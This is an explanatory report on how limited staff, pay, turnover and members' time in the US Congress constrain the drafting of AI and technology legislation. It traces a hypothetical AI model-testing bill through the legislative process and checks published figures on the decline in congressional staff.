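# How Limited Staff and Time Constrain US Technology and AI Legislation

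## Who writes a technology bill in Congress?

The United States Congress makes federal law through two chambers: the House of Representatives, with 435 voting members, and the Senate, with 100. Members sponsor bills and vote on them, but few write the text. Their aides, most of whom are generalists, do that work with a small group of nonpartisan lawyers and analysts. Congress largely decides how much of this help it has, because it funds these people through one annual spending bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the bill covers the two chambers and the nonpartisan support agencies that advise them. These agencies are the Congressional Research Service (CRS) itself, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost.

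Congressional capacity is the staff, knowledge, time and tools that Congress has for making laws and overseeing the executive branch. It includes attention, the limited hours that members and staff can give to any one subject. People who say Congress lacks the capacity to legislate on artificial intelligence may mean any of three shortages, each with a different remedy.

When an office has too few people, work waits until someone is free, and hiring shortens the wait. Hiring helps less with a shortage of time, because members' own time and the congressional calendar are also limited, and a new aide cannot vote in a member's place or add a day to the House schedule. An office with enough staff and time can still lack knowledge, for example if nobody there can tell whether a definition of "AI model" covers the companies the member has in mind. More generalists would not fix that, but a specialist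 or an adviser whom the aides can call might.

### The staff and who pays them

Every House member has a personal office, with staff in Washington and in the home district. The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023) allows each member to employ up to 18 permanent staff and up to four others, such as part-time staff or paid interns, and to set the terms of each job. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of about 15 staff per office, about eight of them in Washington. In Washington, a chief of staff runs the office, a legislative director oversees policy, and a few legislative assistants each cover a set of policy areas, called a portfolio. Other Washington staff answer mail, keep the schedule and deal with the press, while district staff mostly help constituents deal with federal agencies.

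In its job description for legislative assistants, the Senate Employment Office asks for at least three to five years of related policy experience. Legislative assistants follow the issues in their portfolio, draft and track bills and amendments in both chambers, recommend votes, brief the senator for hearings, write floor statements, run oversight projects, approve letters to constituents and meet outside groups. Writing new bills is only one of these duties, and aides have the same duties for every subject they cover. Aides also reach this level early. *Congressional Staff* (Petersen 2010) described career ladders so short that staff can take on substantial responsibilities relatively quickly.

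In October 2026, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no aide employed directly by a House member appeared to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, told Irwin that every other office has a designated person for AI questions, but that AI is "one of multiple things" that person handles. Moran decided to recruit a fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027, in addition to his existing legislative staff. House rules make fellows attractive because a sponsoring employer keeps paying their salary and they do not count against the staff cap. The same rules bar members from hiring consultants or borrowing employees from federal agencies through detail agreements.

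Staff pay comes out of the Members' Representational Allowance, which also covers rent, travel, equipment and mail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Members’ Representational Allowance* (2026), the allowance averages $1.93 million a member in 2026 and ranges from $1.85 million to $2.09 million. The formula has a personnel part, which is the same $1,434,751 for every member, an office part that varies with the district's distance from Washington and the price of space there, and a mail part that depends on the number of addresses in the district. Members can move money between these purposes, and in 2025 they spent an average of 71 percent of the allowance on pay. Unspent money does not carry over to the next year, and a member who overspends owes the difference personally. The formula does not account for the subjects a member works on, so an AI specialist's salary has to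 come from the same sum as the caseworkers' salaries.

Senators have larger budgets for staff and office expenses than House members. The Congressional Research Service's *Senators’ Official Personnel and Office Expense Account (SOPOEA)* (2026) gives a range of $4.3 million to $6.6 million per senator for fiscal 2026, depending mainly on state population. The average, $4.66 million, is about 2.4 times the House figure. Each senator's allowance includes $677,100, based on three salaries, for help with committee work. Senators also decide how many people to employ. A larger staff allows each aide to cover fewer subjects, but a senator usually sits on more committees than a House member, so the office has more subjects to cover.

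Committee staff work for a committee rather than for one member's constituents. The chair hires the majority's aides, and the ranking member, who leads the other party on the committee, hires the minority's. Aides work only on the committee's subjects, so they can spend years on telecommunications or data privacy. The House authorizes committee budgets every two years. *House Committee Funding* (Brudnick, 2025) lists a total of $393.3 million for 2025 and 2026, excluding the Appropriations Committee, which is funded separately. Committees can use this money to hire consultants, but members cannot spend it on their personal offices or use their personal allowances for committee expenses.

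Technical knowledge in Congress therefore tends to start with committee staff. They brief the committee's members, and personal aides then fit the material to their own member's priorities, as Irwin described it. The majority party hires most of these staff, so they can be replaced if an election changes the majority. Members outside the relevant committees have weaker access. Moran, for example, sits on the tax-writing committee, the ethics committee and a select committee on China. The select committee has technology staff but cannot mark up bills.

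Leadership staff are the smallest group. The Speaker, the party leaders and the whips, who count votes, hire them to plan the floor schedule, settle disputes between committees and find out whether a bill can pass. They have to know a little about everything that might come to the floor, but most bills never reach them.

### From idea to floor vote

Suppose a House member who does not sit on the relevant committees wants a law on AI testing. The member's bill, the hypothetical Model Testing Act, would apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a new model, a developer would have to let outside testers check whether the model can help people carry out cyberattacks, and send the results to the Commerce Department.

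A technology bill is usually written by the legislative assistant who covers technology along with, say, energy and veterans' affairs. For an AI testing bill, this aide has to learn what the tests measure, who can run them, whether the Commerce Department could interpret the results, and what rival bills propose. The Congressional Research Service, described as an "in-house think tank" in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), can supply a briefing, and companies and advocacy groups will offer drafts. If a hearing on veterans' hospitals fills the week, the AI bill waits. A colleague with a free afternoon would have to learn the subject from the beginning before taking over, so when the aide is busy, the office has no one else who knows enough to work on the bill.

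Once the aide has a page or two of policy points, the aide takes them to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn them into statutory text. The Senate has its own office under a separate provision of the U.S. Code (2006). The House office must stay impartial on policy, and under the U.S. Code's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2022) it owes members the confidentiality that any lawyer owes a client. Its lawyers know drafting and the existing law in their field, but they need the aide to supply the policy. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel has described the work as a consultation with members, their assistants and expert advisers. For the Model Testing Act, a drafter would have to ask when an updated model counts as new, whether the duty covers a model used only internally, and what happens to a company that refuses. An aide who does not know has to go back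 to the member, to CRS or to a lobbyist. If the aide's answer is vague, the text will be too, and an agency or a court will later have to interpret it.

The draft can also be delayed because the lawyers are busy with other bills. By statute, they serve House negotiators in conference with the Senate first, then committees, then members managing a floor debate, and individual members last, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). The head of the office may also limit, with the Speaker's approval, the share of its resources that goes to any one member. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) reported that the office prepared 30,494 bills in 2023 and 2024, nearly three times the number that members introduced. Hiring reduces the workload slowly because the lawyers who are expert in a field must also train the newcomers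 to it. A member in a hurry can draft a bill without the office, since House rules do not generally require its help. Burke also described a new "formatting only" track for members who want their own text formatted without legal review.

Introducing the bill takes almost no time. The House Parliamentarian, acting for the Speaker, then refers it to committee. The Model Testing Act would probably go to Energy and Commerce, which handles interstate commerce, and perhaps also to the Science Committee if the bill gave work to the government's standards laboratory. Each additional committee adds another set of staff who must study the bill and another chair who can hold it.

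Most bills go no further. The majority's leaders and staff on each committee select the relatively small percentage that they think deserve more work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025). To do this well for an AI bill, staff must judge whether the testing it calls for is possible, what the bill would cost companies, and whether the chair and the party want it. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a bill stalled because staff had no time to study it or because the chair disliked it, since no decision is recorded in either case. This makes it hard to measure how much the staff shortage matters.

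If the chair does want the bill, the committee may hold a hearing, for which its staff find witnesses and write background memos, though the rules don't require one. The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where it amends the bill and votes on it. The chair chooses the starting text, which is often a full substitute that reflects negotiations before the meeting. Every provision in that text survives unless a member writes an amendment and wins a majority for it. The markup can take place no earlier than the third calendar day of notice, so a chair who gives notice on Monday can hold it on Wednesday. The text may appear only 24 hours ahead. In that time, a committee member's personal aide, who may never have worked on the subject, has to read a technical bill, find its weak points, get amendments drafted and brief the member.

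Committee members can challenge the chair's control of the agenda, but they very rarely try. Any member can force a vote on whether to take up a bill, and a majority can compel a meeting on a bill that the chair has ignored. The chair usually acts for the majority party, and the Congressional Research Service describes control of the agenda as central to that party's power in the House. Adding aides would not change that control.

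After the committee votes to send the bill to the House, CBO estimates its cost, as the law requires for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Its analysts would have to work out how many people the Commerce Department needs to read the test results. They would also have to consider what the tests would cost developers, since the law asks CBO to identify costly mandates on private companies. If the bill also displaced state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption, CBO would count that as a mandate on the states. Analysts may have no earlier program to compare with a new kind of regulation. Committee staff often ask for informal advice before the markup to avoid surprises, which adds to the analysts' work. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, CBO director Phillip Swagel asked for $76.3 million for fiscal 2027, 85 percent of it for pay and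 benefits. The speed of CBO's estimates depends mostly on how many analysts it has and what else Congress has asked of them.

The majority's leaders decide whether the House will vote on a bill. If the Model Testing Act has broad support, they can bring it up under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Otherwise it usually needs a special rule from the Rules Committee, whose majority follows the Speaker, to set the length of debate and which amendments members may offer. Floor time is scarce, and leaders use it for their own priorities. Deadlines at this stage can also leave too little time for the legal check. Ballou (2019), in *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, told appropriators that when the drafting lawyers worked to the schedules of the Rules Committee and the House floor, they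 could at best offer formatting, and that the quality of the work sometimes suffered.

A sponsor who cannot get a separate vote may try to attach the text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill. According to Irwin, three export control bills that Moran has cosponsored could be attached this way. Burke counted more than 1,387 amendments submitted to the Rules Committee for the 2025 defense bill. The House agreed to 338 of them, and the bill grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484. The Model Testing Act could become law as a few pages of such a bill, and few of the members who voted for it would have had time to read them.

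If the House passes it as a separate bill, it goes to the Senate, which has its own committees and committee staff. Most contested bills need 60 votes there to end debate. If a single senator objects to a quick vote, the leaders may have to spend several days of floor time on the bill or set it aside. If the two chambers pass different texts, negotiators have to agree on one, and both chambers have to vote again. A bill that has not cleared both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and the sponsor has to introduce it again.

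## How many staff does Congress have, and how long do they stay?

The House and Senate employed about 15,100 people in 2022, many of whom never work on a bill. Neither chamber appears to publish an official headcount by type of office, so CRS researchers count the names in congressional telephone directories. Using this method, Petersen found 8,831 House staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, a rise of less than 5 percent. The Senate's staff grew faster, from 4,916 people in 1987 to 6,019 in 2022 (Petersen and Wolanin 2023, *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*). The full Senate series starts in 1987 because earlier directories left out aides in senators' state offices.

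The directories are a rough guide, since they may omit some staff and list others who have left. From 2020, Petersen stopped double-counting House aides who appear under two offices, which lowered each year's total by about 250. Comparisons between years before and after this change therefore slightly overstate losses.

### Where the jobs went

The House total barely changed because staff losses in some kinds of offices offset gains in others. The table excludes a few dozen congressional commission staff.

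| House staff | 1977 | 1992 | 2009 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal offices | 6,556 | 6,932 | 7,360 | 6,329 | 6,680 |
| Committees | 1,891 | 2,233 | 1,362 | 1,320 | 1,170 |
| Leadership | 62 | 106 | 219 | 238 | 188 |
| Officers and officials | 271 | 537 | 828 | 1,122 | 1,190 |
| All House staff | 8,831 | 9,836 | 9,808 | 9,034 | 9,247 |

Committees lost the most staff. About two-thirds of their losses since 1992 came in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut 689 committee jobs in one year. The House never restored those jobs. Energy and Commerce, where the Model Testing Act would probably go, had 88 staff in 2023, down from 96 in 2014. Those 88 include both parties' staff, and they also cover health care, energy and telecommunications.

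The officers and officials group grew the most. It runs the House's computers, payroll and security, and the Chief Administrative Officer alone had more than 900 employees in the first half of 2026, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *CAO Semiannual Report January* (2026). Some of the growth helps with lawmaking, because Petersen also counts the Office of Legislative Counsel and the Parliamentarian in this group. Excluding officers and officials, the House had about 6 percent fewer staff in 2023 than in 1977.

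House members' personal offices grew slightly between 1977 and 2023, but only because members hired more staff in their districts. The average office's district staff rose from 5.4 to 6.7, while its Washington staff fell from 9.5 to 8.4. Washington personal staff and committee staff together fell by about a fifth, from 6,057 to 4,877. These two groups include nearly all of the House's policy staff.

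The *Congressional Capacity Brief* from New America, a Washington think tank, gives a steeper drop in the share of staff working in the capital, from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to about 50 percent. In Petersen's counts for House personal offices, the share fell from 64 percent in 1977 to 49 percent in 2004, then recovered to 56 percent in 2023, so members have moved some of the jobs back.

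House staff peaked at 10,004 in 2008. Petersen (2021), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels*, reported that the House had lost 14 percent of its staff since 2009, but the yearly counts show a loss of 8 percent for the House as a whole and 14 percent for personal offices alone. By 2023, after the House raised their budgets, personal offices had regained about 350 of the 1,031 jobs they had lost.

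In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Omar Awan uses payroll records to show that House staffing rose with office budgets in 2023 and began to fall again in 2025, after budgets had stayed flat. Awan, a former House official who founded the data firm HillClimbers, also found that offices were relying more on interns. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of staff assistants and legislative correspondents, the usual first jobs in Congress, fell by 16 percent to 1,574. More than 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025. Interns can take over mail and simple research, but only 13 percent of those who have served since 2009 stayed in the House or came back, so offices are training fewer of the junior staff who later become legislative assistants.

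Members have also moved money from policy to publicity. *Expertise acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2024) reviews earlier research and describes falling pay and resources for legislative and committee staff as members gave priority to communications and constituent service. Hiring another press aide leaves less of the allowance for a policy aide. In Awan's figures, communications staff are the only permanent staff whose numbers have grown since 2019, though slowly, which suggests that the shift has continued. A press aide's work also shows results sooner than a policy aide's. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff and salaries, counted 61,032 press releases from Congress in 2025 (*Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review*, 2026), whereas a technology bill may take years to reach a vote, if it ever does.

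Senate staffing has followed a similar but milder pattern. Senators' Washington staff grew by only 7 percent between 1987 and 2022, while their state staff grew by 77 percent, from 935 to 1,655. Senate committees lost about 28 percent of their staff between 1980 and 1999 but later regained most of them. The Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, which handles many technology bills, had 71 staff in 2022, up from 62 in 2013.

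### Two claims about the decline

In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, Beth Simone Noveck, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staffs were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980 and that in-house expertise at CRS, GAO and CBO had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. Both figures support the argument that Congress has too little help to do its job.

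Noveck's source for the 40 percent figure is Petersen's report, which covers only the House. The figure is accurate for the House, where committee staff fell from 1,991 in 1980 to 1,170 in 2023, but not for Congress as a whole. The next table compares staffing in several starting years with 2022, the latest year for which CRS has counted both chambers.

| Change in committee staff to 2022, from | House | Senate | Both chambers |
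|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | −38% | +10% | −20% |
| 1980 | −41% | −9% | −28% |
| 1992 | −47% | −2% | −31% |
| 1995 | −6% | +30% | +9% |

Congress has lost nearly a third of its committee staff since 1992 but has gained some since 1995. A sharp drop in 1995 accounts for most of the difference. Committees are well below their 1980s size, but they have not shrunk steadily since then. A committee that struggled with a technology bill in 2023 had about as many staff as its counterpart in the late 1990s.

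The table behind the 45 percent figure does not support it. Noveck cites a post on the LegBranch website, *Legislative Branch Support Staffing Down 45 Percent Since 1975*, which quotes *Vital Stats* (2017), an article from the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. *Vital Stats* gives 45 percent as the combined loss from 1975 to 2015. But the underlying table, Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017), shows that CRS, GAO and CBO had 5,839 staff in 1975 and 3,833 in 2015, a fall of 34 percent. Even measured from 1978, when staffing was highest that decade, the fall is 41 percent.

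The period also ends in 2015, ten years before Noveck spoke. The three agencies lost a combined 2,006 jobs, 1,916 of them at GAO. CRS, which answers aides' questions directly, shrank by 18 percent, while CBO grew by 22 percent. The mid-1970s are also a high baseline, because Congress had just expanded CRS and created CBO. Measured from 1965, combined staff fell by 15 percent and CRS more than doubled. These totals count the agencies' technical specialists, a much smaller group, together with the rest of their staff.

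### What staff earn

The latest pay figures for House personal offices come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). For each job, CRS sampled up to 45 offices and included only people who held the same title in the same office all year, so the medians exclude anyone who quit or was promoted during the year. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

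| House personal office job | Median pay, 2025 | Change since 2021 | Change since 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $61,643 | +14% | +6% |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,921 | −5% | +8% |
| Legislative assistant | $80,110 | +11% | +4% |
| Senior legislative assistant | $91,171 | +11% | no data |
| Communications director | $105,296 | +1% | −11% |
| Legislative director | $122,657 | +6% | −1% |
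| Chief of staff | $190,046 | −7% | −2% |

Legislative assistants' median pay fell from about $80,000 in 2006 to $68,000 by 2016, then returned to $80,000 in 2022, where it has stayed. The 2022 increase followed a 21 percent rise in the budgets of House personal offices and a new salary floor of $45,000. Since 2001, legislative assistants' pay has grown about as much as that of federal civil servants in Washington.

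The House has also raised the maximum salary for a personal aide, which was $168,411 from 2009 to 2019 and is $228,000 in 2026. The higher maximum helps an office keep a chief of staff but does little for legislative assistants, because the best-paid one in the 2025 sample earned only about $92,000.

House committees pay more for policy work than members' offices do. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025) gives a 2024 median of $120,873 for a professional staff member on a House committee and $78,605 for a legislative assistant in a member's office. Senate staff also earn more than House staff, with 2025 medians for all jobs of $80,215 and $70,882 before year-end bonuses, according to LegiStorm. A House member's aide who has become good at technology policy can therefore earn more by moving to a committee or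 to the Senate, and the member then has to train a replacement.

### How long they stay

The Congressional Research Service compared how long staff had held their positions in each year from 2006 to 2016. In House personal offices, the median rose by at least six months for three job titles and did not change for 13. On House committees, it rose for nine titles and did not change for four. In senators' offices, it rose for ten and did not change for eight. These figures measure time in one position, so a promotion ends the count just as a resignation does, but they give no sign that staff were leaving their jobs sooner over that decade.

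LegiStorm's data on departures look worse. Keturah Hetrick (2023) traced a slow decline in House retention from about 2009 in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*. In 2021, the year of the attack on the Capitol and the second year of the pandemic, turnover was 55 percent higher than in 2020. The larger budgets and the salary floor arrived in 2022, when the House also voted to let aides form unions, as the Washington Examiner's *House staff turnover stuck at second worst rate ever* noted. Retention improved by 8 percent that year, but turnover was still the second worst since LegiStorm's records began in 2001.

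An 8 percent improvement is small for a 21 percent budget increase, and pay may not explain all of it, since some aides would probably have stayed anyway as the shocks of 2021 faded. But offices needed time to turn larger budgets into raises and new hires, so a single year may understate the effect of the increase.

Turnover in 2025 was high again, at least in the House. LegiStorm's turnover index weights departures by salary, so a score of 0.5 means that staff earning half of an office's pay left within a year. For 2025, LegiStorm reports averages of 0.72 for House offices and 0.29 for Senate offices. The House figure is hard to accept at face value because LegiStorm also reports that the worst House office had five times the average, which would mean replacing the whole staff more than three times in a year. The gap between the chambers is more believable than the exact House figure. LegiStorm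 also found nearly 75 percent more turnover in Republican than in Democratic House offices, and attributed much of the difference to Republican members of Congress who moved to executive branch posts in early 2025.

Aides can lose their jobs because of an election, however well they are paid. Fong and colleagues matched House and Senate payroll records to election results from 2010 to 2018 to see which aides still worked anywhere in Congress at the end of the year after each election. In the median office, 68 percent of staff remained when the member won reelection, 39 percent when the member retired, and 30 percent when the member lost. They also compared the staff of incumbents who narrowly won with the staff of those who narrowly lost, since these offices should otherwise be similar. The odds of leaving Congress were about 56 percent higher for the losers' staff.

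### Why aides stay generalists

A House office that wanted a full-time AI specialist would have to fit that person within its staff limit. Congress set the cap of 18 permanent staff in 1975 and the allowance for four others in 1979, and has kept both while the population has grown. Brookings calculated in 2017 that the average House member represented about 200,000 more people than 30 years earlier.

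House offices usually run out of money for salaries before they reach the cap on staff. An office that pays its chief of staff, legislative director, communications director and district director the 2025 medians spends about $546,000 on them, which leaves about $889,000 from the personnel part of the 2026 allowance. With that, it can hire 11 more people at about $81,000 each, which brings it to the House average of 15, or 14 more at about $63,500 each, which brings it to the cap of 18. The lower salary is less than the median caseworker earns. A member can also use the rest of the allowance for salaries, but that money has to cover rent and travel too. Raising the cap without raising the allowance would therefore help few offices.

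The work also makes it harder for aides to specialize. A member votes on every subject that reaches the floor, so the few policy aides have to cover all those subjects. If one aide works only on AI, the others must take over that aide's share of farm policy, taxes and defense. The member may also gain little from having an AI specialist, since members outside the relevant committees have few chances to shape an AI bill.

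Aides also have a career incentive to be generalists, because the best-paid policy job in a personal office is legislative director, who has to oversee every portfolio. Many aides don't plan to stay long enough to become experts. New America found that roughly half of the staff who hoped to move to the private sector wanted to become lobbyists. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* reports that a record 866 members and staff moved to lobbying in 2025, 60 percent more than in 2024.

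### Who takes training, and why

Staff could still learn a subject through training, and Fong and colleagues studied who does. They started from the economist Gary Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific skills. General skills, such as typing or management, are useful to many employers, so workers will pay for the training themselves. Firm-specific skills are useful mainly to the current employer, which can keep most of the gain without raising pay, so workers have little reason to learn them unless the employer bears some of the cost, for example by giving them time off. The study treats Congress as a single firm, so a skill useful in any congressional office but in few other places counts as firm-specific.

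An aide who expects to lose their job soon has more reason to learn a general skill, which will help them find another job, and less reason to learn a skill that only Congress values. The researchers could therefore tell which kind of skill the training taught by looking at who attended.

The researchers chose training in oversight, the work of investigating the executive branch. Three nonprofit groups, the Project on Government Oversight, the Levin Center and the Lugar Center, gave them attendance and application records from 2011 to 2021, which they linked to the payroll data. The groups' free courses included monthly seminars of about an hour and two-day bootcamps with about 12 hours of instruction.

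Aides attended fewer sessions when their jobs were less secure. An average office sent 0.025 staff to each session, or one person for every 40 sessions. In a member's last term, the number was 0.015 lower than in the same member's earlier terms, a drop equal to more than half the average. Because some members leave unexpectedly, the researchers ran a second test on senators who were up for reelection. The result pointed in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive. Together, the results suggest that aides see oversight as a skill for use inside Congress.

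The researchers then looked at aides whose party held the presidency. Understanding congressional investigations should be worth more outside Congress to these aides, because federal agencies need people who understand them and presidents fill political jobs from their own party. The last-term drop was smaller for these aides, as predicted, but the difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in only one of four versions of the test, so the support is weak.

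Aides who attended or applied for a training course left Congress at a rate about 30 percent lower than other aides did. Those who attended did not stay longer than those who only applied, so the courses may not have kept anyone in Congress. Fong and colleagues suggest that applicants learn the skill somewhere, since other groups offer similar training, and that members of Congress then work to keep them. The pattern would be the same if the applicants were ambitious aides who already planned a career in Congress.

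If oversight is a firm-specific skill, more free courses will do little on their own. Members would have to release staff to attend them, and aides would need some assurance that the skill will still be useful to them in two years. The researchers suggest larger committee staffs that keep their jobs when the chair changes, and measures that encourage members to stay, such as higher salaries. Members' pay is frozen at $174,000, less than the median chief of staff earned in 2025, and has lost about a third of its value since 2001.

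Fong and colleagues warn that knowledge of a policy subject, unlike knowledge of oversight, could well be useful to employers outside Congress. An aide who understands how developers test AI models, for example, has something to offer an AI company, a lobbying firm or a federal agency. If so, aides would study the subject without any subsidy, and would study harder if their member's seat looked unsafe. Congress could train such aides easily but would struggle to keep them. Paying for more AI courses could then speed up departures, while raising pay would do more good for policy staff than for oversight staff. The lobbying figures fit this account but do not prove it, since firms also hire former aides for their contacts.

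However, some of the knowledge behind a technology bill is hard to sell to other employers. An aide has to know how to turn a testing rule into definitions that a drafter can use, and which committees will claim jurisdiction over the bill. Fong and colleagues place a good relationship with the Office of Legislative Counsel near the firm-specific end of the scale. When a member is about to leave, aides have the least reason to acquire such knowledge, and the member has little reason to pay for it.

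House offices sent about two more people to a session when the House was on a break than when it was voting. This is the finding most likely to apply to courses on any subject, including AI, because they would compete for the same staff time. The result is also only weakly significant, and the Senate shows no such effect, but House offices have smaller staffs and the House generally considers more legislation.

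## How much time can an office give to one technical subject?

House offices can send more aides to training during breaks partly because aides work shorter weeks when the House is not voting, but even then they have few free hours. A House legislative assistant who covers five policy areas probably has about four hours a week for each one to read bills, call experts and draft. This estimate relies partly on assumptions about how aides use their week, because surveys of Congress measure total hours worked but not hours per subject.

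### The member's week

The majority party sets the House calendar, so the calendar can change with an election. In 2026, members were in their districts before the November election, with votes due to resume on November 9 (House Press Gallery, *2026 House Calendar*, 2025). Democrats will hold the majority from January, and their incoming majority leader released the 2027 calendar on November 20 (House Democratic Whip, *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar*, 2026).

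A week in session can have fewer working days than the calendar suggests. For the week of November 16, 2026, the House Majority Leader's *Weekly Schedule* listed the first votes for 6:30 p.m. on Tuesday, which let members fly in that day. Tuesday's bills included one on tribal buffalo herds, one on cormorants and one on a land transfer to a tribe in California. A member who wanted to cast informed votes needed an aide's briefing on each bill.

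The most detailed figures on members' hours come from *Life in Congress* (2013), by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, and SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. In 2011 they sent questionnaires to 194 randomly chosen House members. Only 25 replied, so one member's answer can move a result by several points. But the respondents resembled the whole House in age, party and length of service, and the hours they reported roughly match those in a 1998 Pew survey, in which 70 percent of members reported working at least 70 hours a week.

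The members reported working 70 hours a week when the House was in session and 59 when it was not. They divided their time as follows.

| Activity | In Washington | In the district |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation and policy | 35% | 12% |
| Constituent services | 17% | 32% |
| Campaign work, including fundraising | 17% | 18% |
| Press | 9% | 14% |
| Managing the office | 7% | 7% |
| Family, friends and personal time | 15% | 17% |

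These shares imply that members spend 20 to 30 hours of a session week on policy. A member who worked all 70 hours in Washington would spend about 29 hours on it, and one who worked three of the seven days in the district would spend about 21. The lower figure is closer for most members, since 78 percent said they spent more than 40 weekends a year at home. Travel cuts into the week too. Some members from the West Coast and beyond need 12 to 16 hours door to door, and a few need 24.

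Those 20 to 30 hours have to cover hearings, markups, talks with colleagues and meetings with staff on every subject that comes before the member, and reading has to fit in whatever time is left. The foundation also printed one member's schedule for March 6, 2012, with identifying details changed. It had 15 entries between 9 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. A hearing on agriculture spending overlapped for an hour and a half with a classified briefing on Iran, and an hour of fundraising calls at party headquarters overlapped with two meetings. The member had three half-hour gaps and no time set aside for reading, which members usually do at home at night. This was only one day, but probably not an unusual one, since Roll Call's *All Work?* (2014) reported an average of about 13 meetings a day.

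About half of members thought they gave legislation the right amount of time, and a third thought they gave it too little. A larger share, 43 percent, wanted more time for campaign work, although in a group this small the difference is about two people. Even more, 68 percent, disagreed that they had adequate control of their schedules.

### The aide's week

The same project also surveyed congressional staff and got far more replies, 1,432 from 10,983 people contacted, or 13 percent, according to Roll Call's *Survey Details Challenges, Upsides for Capitol Hill Staff* (2012). Washington aides reported working 53 hours a week when their chamber was in session and 43 when it was not, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Life in Congress*. Staff in district and state offices worked 45 to 47 hours a week all year. A third of all staff, and nearly half of policy and research staff,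 disagreed that they usually had enough time to get everything done.

A second source is the Congressional Capacity Survey, which a group of political scientists and think-tank researchers ran in 2017 and 2019. The first round went to 8,485 Washington aides to members, committees and party leaders, and 441 replied. The two rounds together drew nearly 800 replies. *Congressional Brain Drain*, by Furnas and LaPira, reported that more than 65 percent of respondents worked at least 50 hours a week and 20 percent worked at least 60. Among senior staff, 65 percent worked at least 60 hours.

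Furnas and LaPira also found that the average legislative aide works on two to six issue areas every day. An aide's full portfolio may be larger, since some subjects come up only once a month. Most of the aides who managed portfolios had worked in Congress for only one or two years. Longer-serving aides knew more about procedure and major policy topics, whatever their assignments, so they probably need less time to understand a new bill.

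About 5 percent of the aides who received the 2017 questionnaire answered it, which limits what anyone can conclude. The researchers gave a margin of error of 4.5 points, which would be correct if the 441 respondents had been drawn at random from the 8,485 recipients. But the aides chose whether to answer, and the margin does not account for that. The survey understates working hours if the busiest aides ignored it, and overstates them if the most frustrated aides were the most likely to reply. The researchers have no answers from the other 8,000 or so aides to check for either bias.

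The figures on hours are still somewhat reliable, because the foundation's earlier survey, which used a different questionnaire and had a higher response rate, also found a workweek of more than 50 hours during session. The evidence on staff opinions is weaker. *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) describes another survey from the same Congress, which went to more than 12,000 aides and drew 525 replies. Most respondents thought their offices had the skills to do the job, a more positive view than Furnas and LaPira reported. With response rates of 4 and 5 percent, neither survey can settle whether offices have the skills they need.

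### What senior aides say about members' time

Between August and October 2016, the Congressional Management Foundation asked senior aides how important various conditions were for their chamber to function, and how satisfied they were with each. Good Authority, a political science website, puts the number of respondents at 184. Sixty-seven percent called it very important that members have "adequate time and resources to understand, consider and deliberate policy and legislation," but only 6 percent were very satisfied on that point, according to the foundation's *State of the Congress* (2017).

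The foundation ranked problems by the gap between those two percentages. Staff knowledge came first, with a gap of 68 points, and members' time came second with 61. This method ignores everyone who was somewhat satisfied. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* gives the full range of answers, and on these the order reverses:

| Senior aides' satisfaction, 2016 | Staff knowledge and skills | Members' time and resources |
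|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 15% | 6% |
| Somewhat satisfied | 40% | 18% |
| Neutral | 11% | 10% |
| Somewhat dissatisfied | 28% | 39% |
| Very dissatisfied | 5% | 23% |

More than half of the senior aides were at least somewhat satisfied with staff skills, but 62 percent were dissatisfied with members' time and resources. Because the question combined time and resources, an aide who thought Congress needed more staff could have given the same answer as one who thought members spent too much time traveling.

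The foundation repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 but changed who answered it. For *State of the Congress 2022*, Goldschmidt (2022) collected the names of nearly 400 respected aides from contacts in and around Congress, and 128 of those aides took part. She also asked about Congress as a whole, whereas the 2016 survey asked aides about their own chamber. For the 2023 edition, the foundation emailed about 2,723 senior aides, and 138 replied, again about 5 percent. Both later editions exclude neutral and "don't know" answers from their percentages, which makes the remaining figures larger.

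*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reported gains on nearly all of its eight measures of capacity between 2022 and 2023. The share of aides who were very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise inside Congress rose by 20 points. Satisfaction with human resources support rose by 8 points and with technology by 6. Time for members to study and deliberate was not among the three largest gains. Some of the improvement may come from a change in who was surveyed, since aides chosen for their devotion to the institution may be harder to please than aides who answered a general email.

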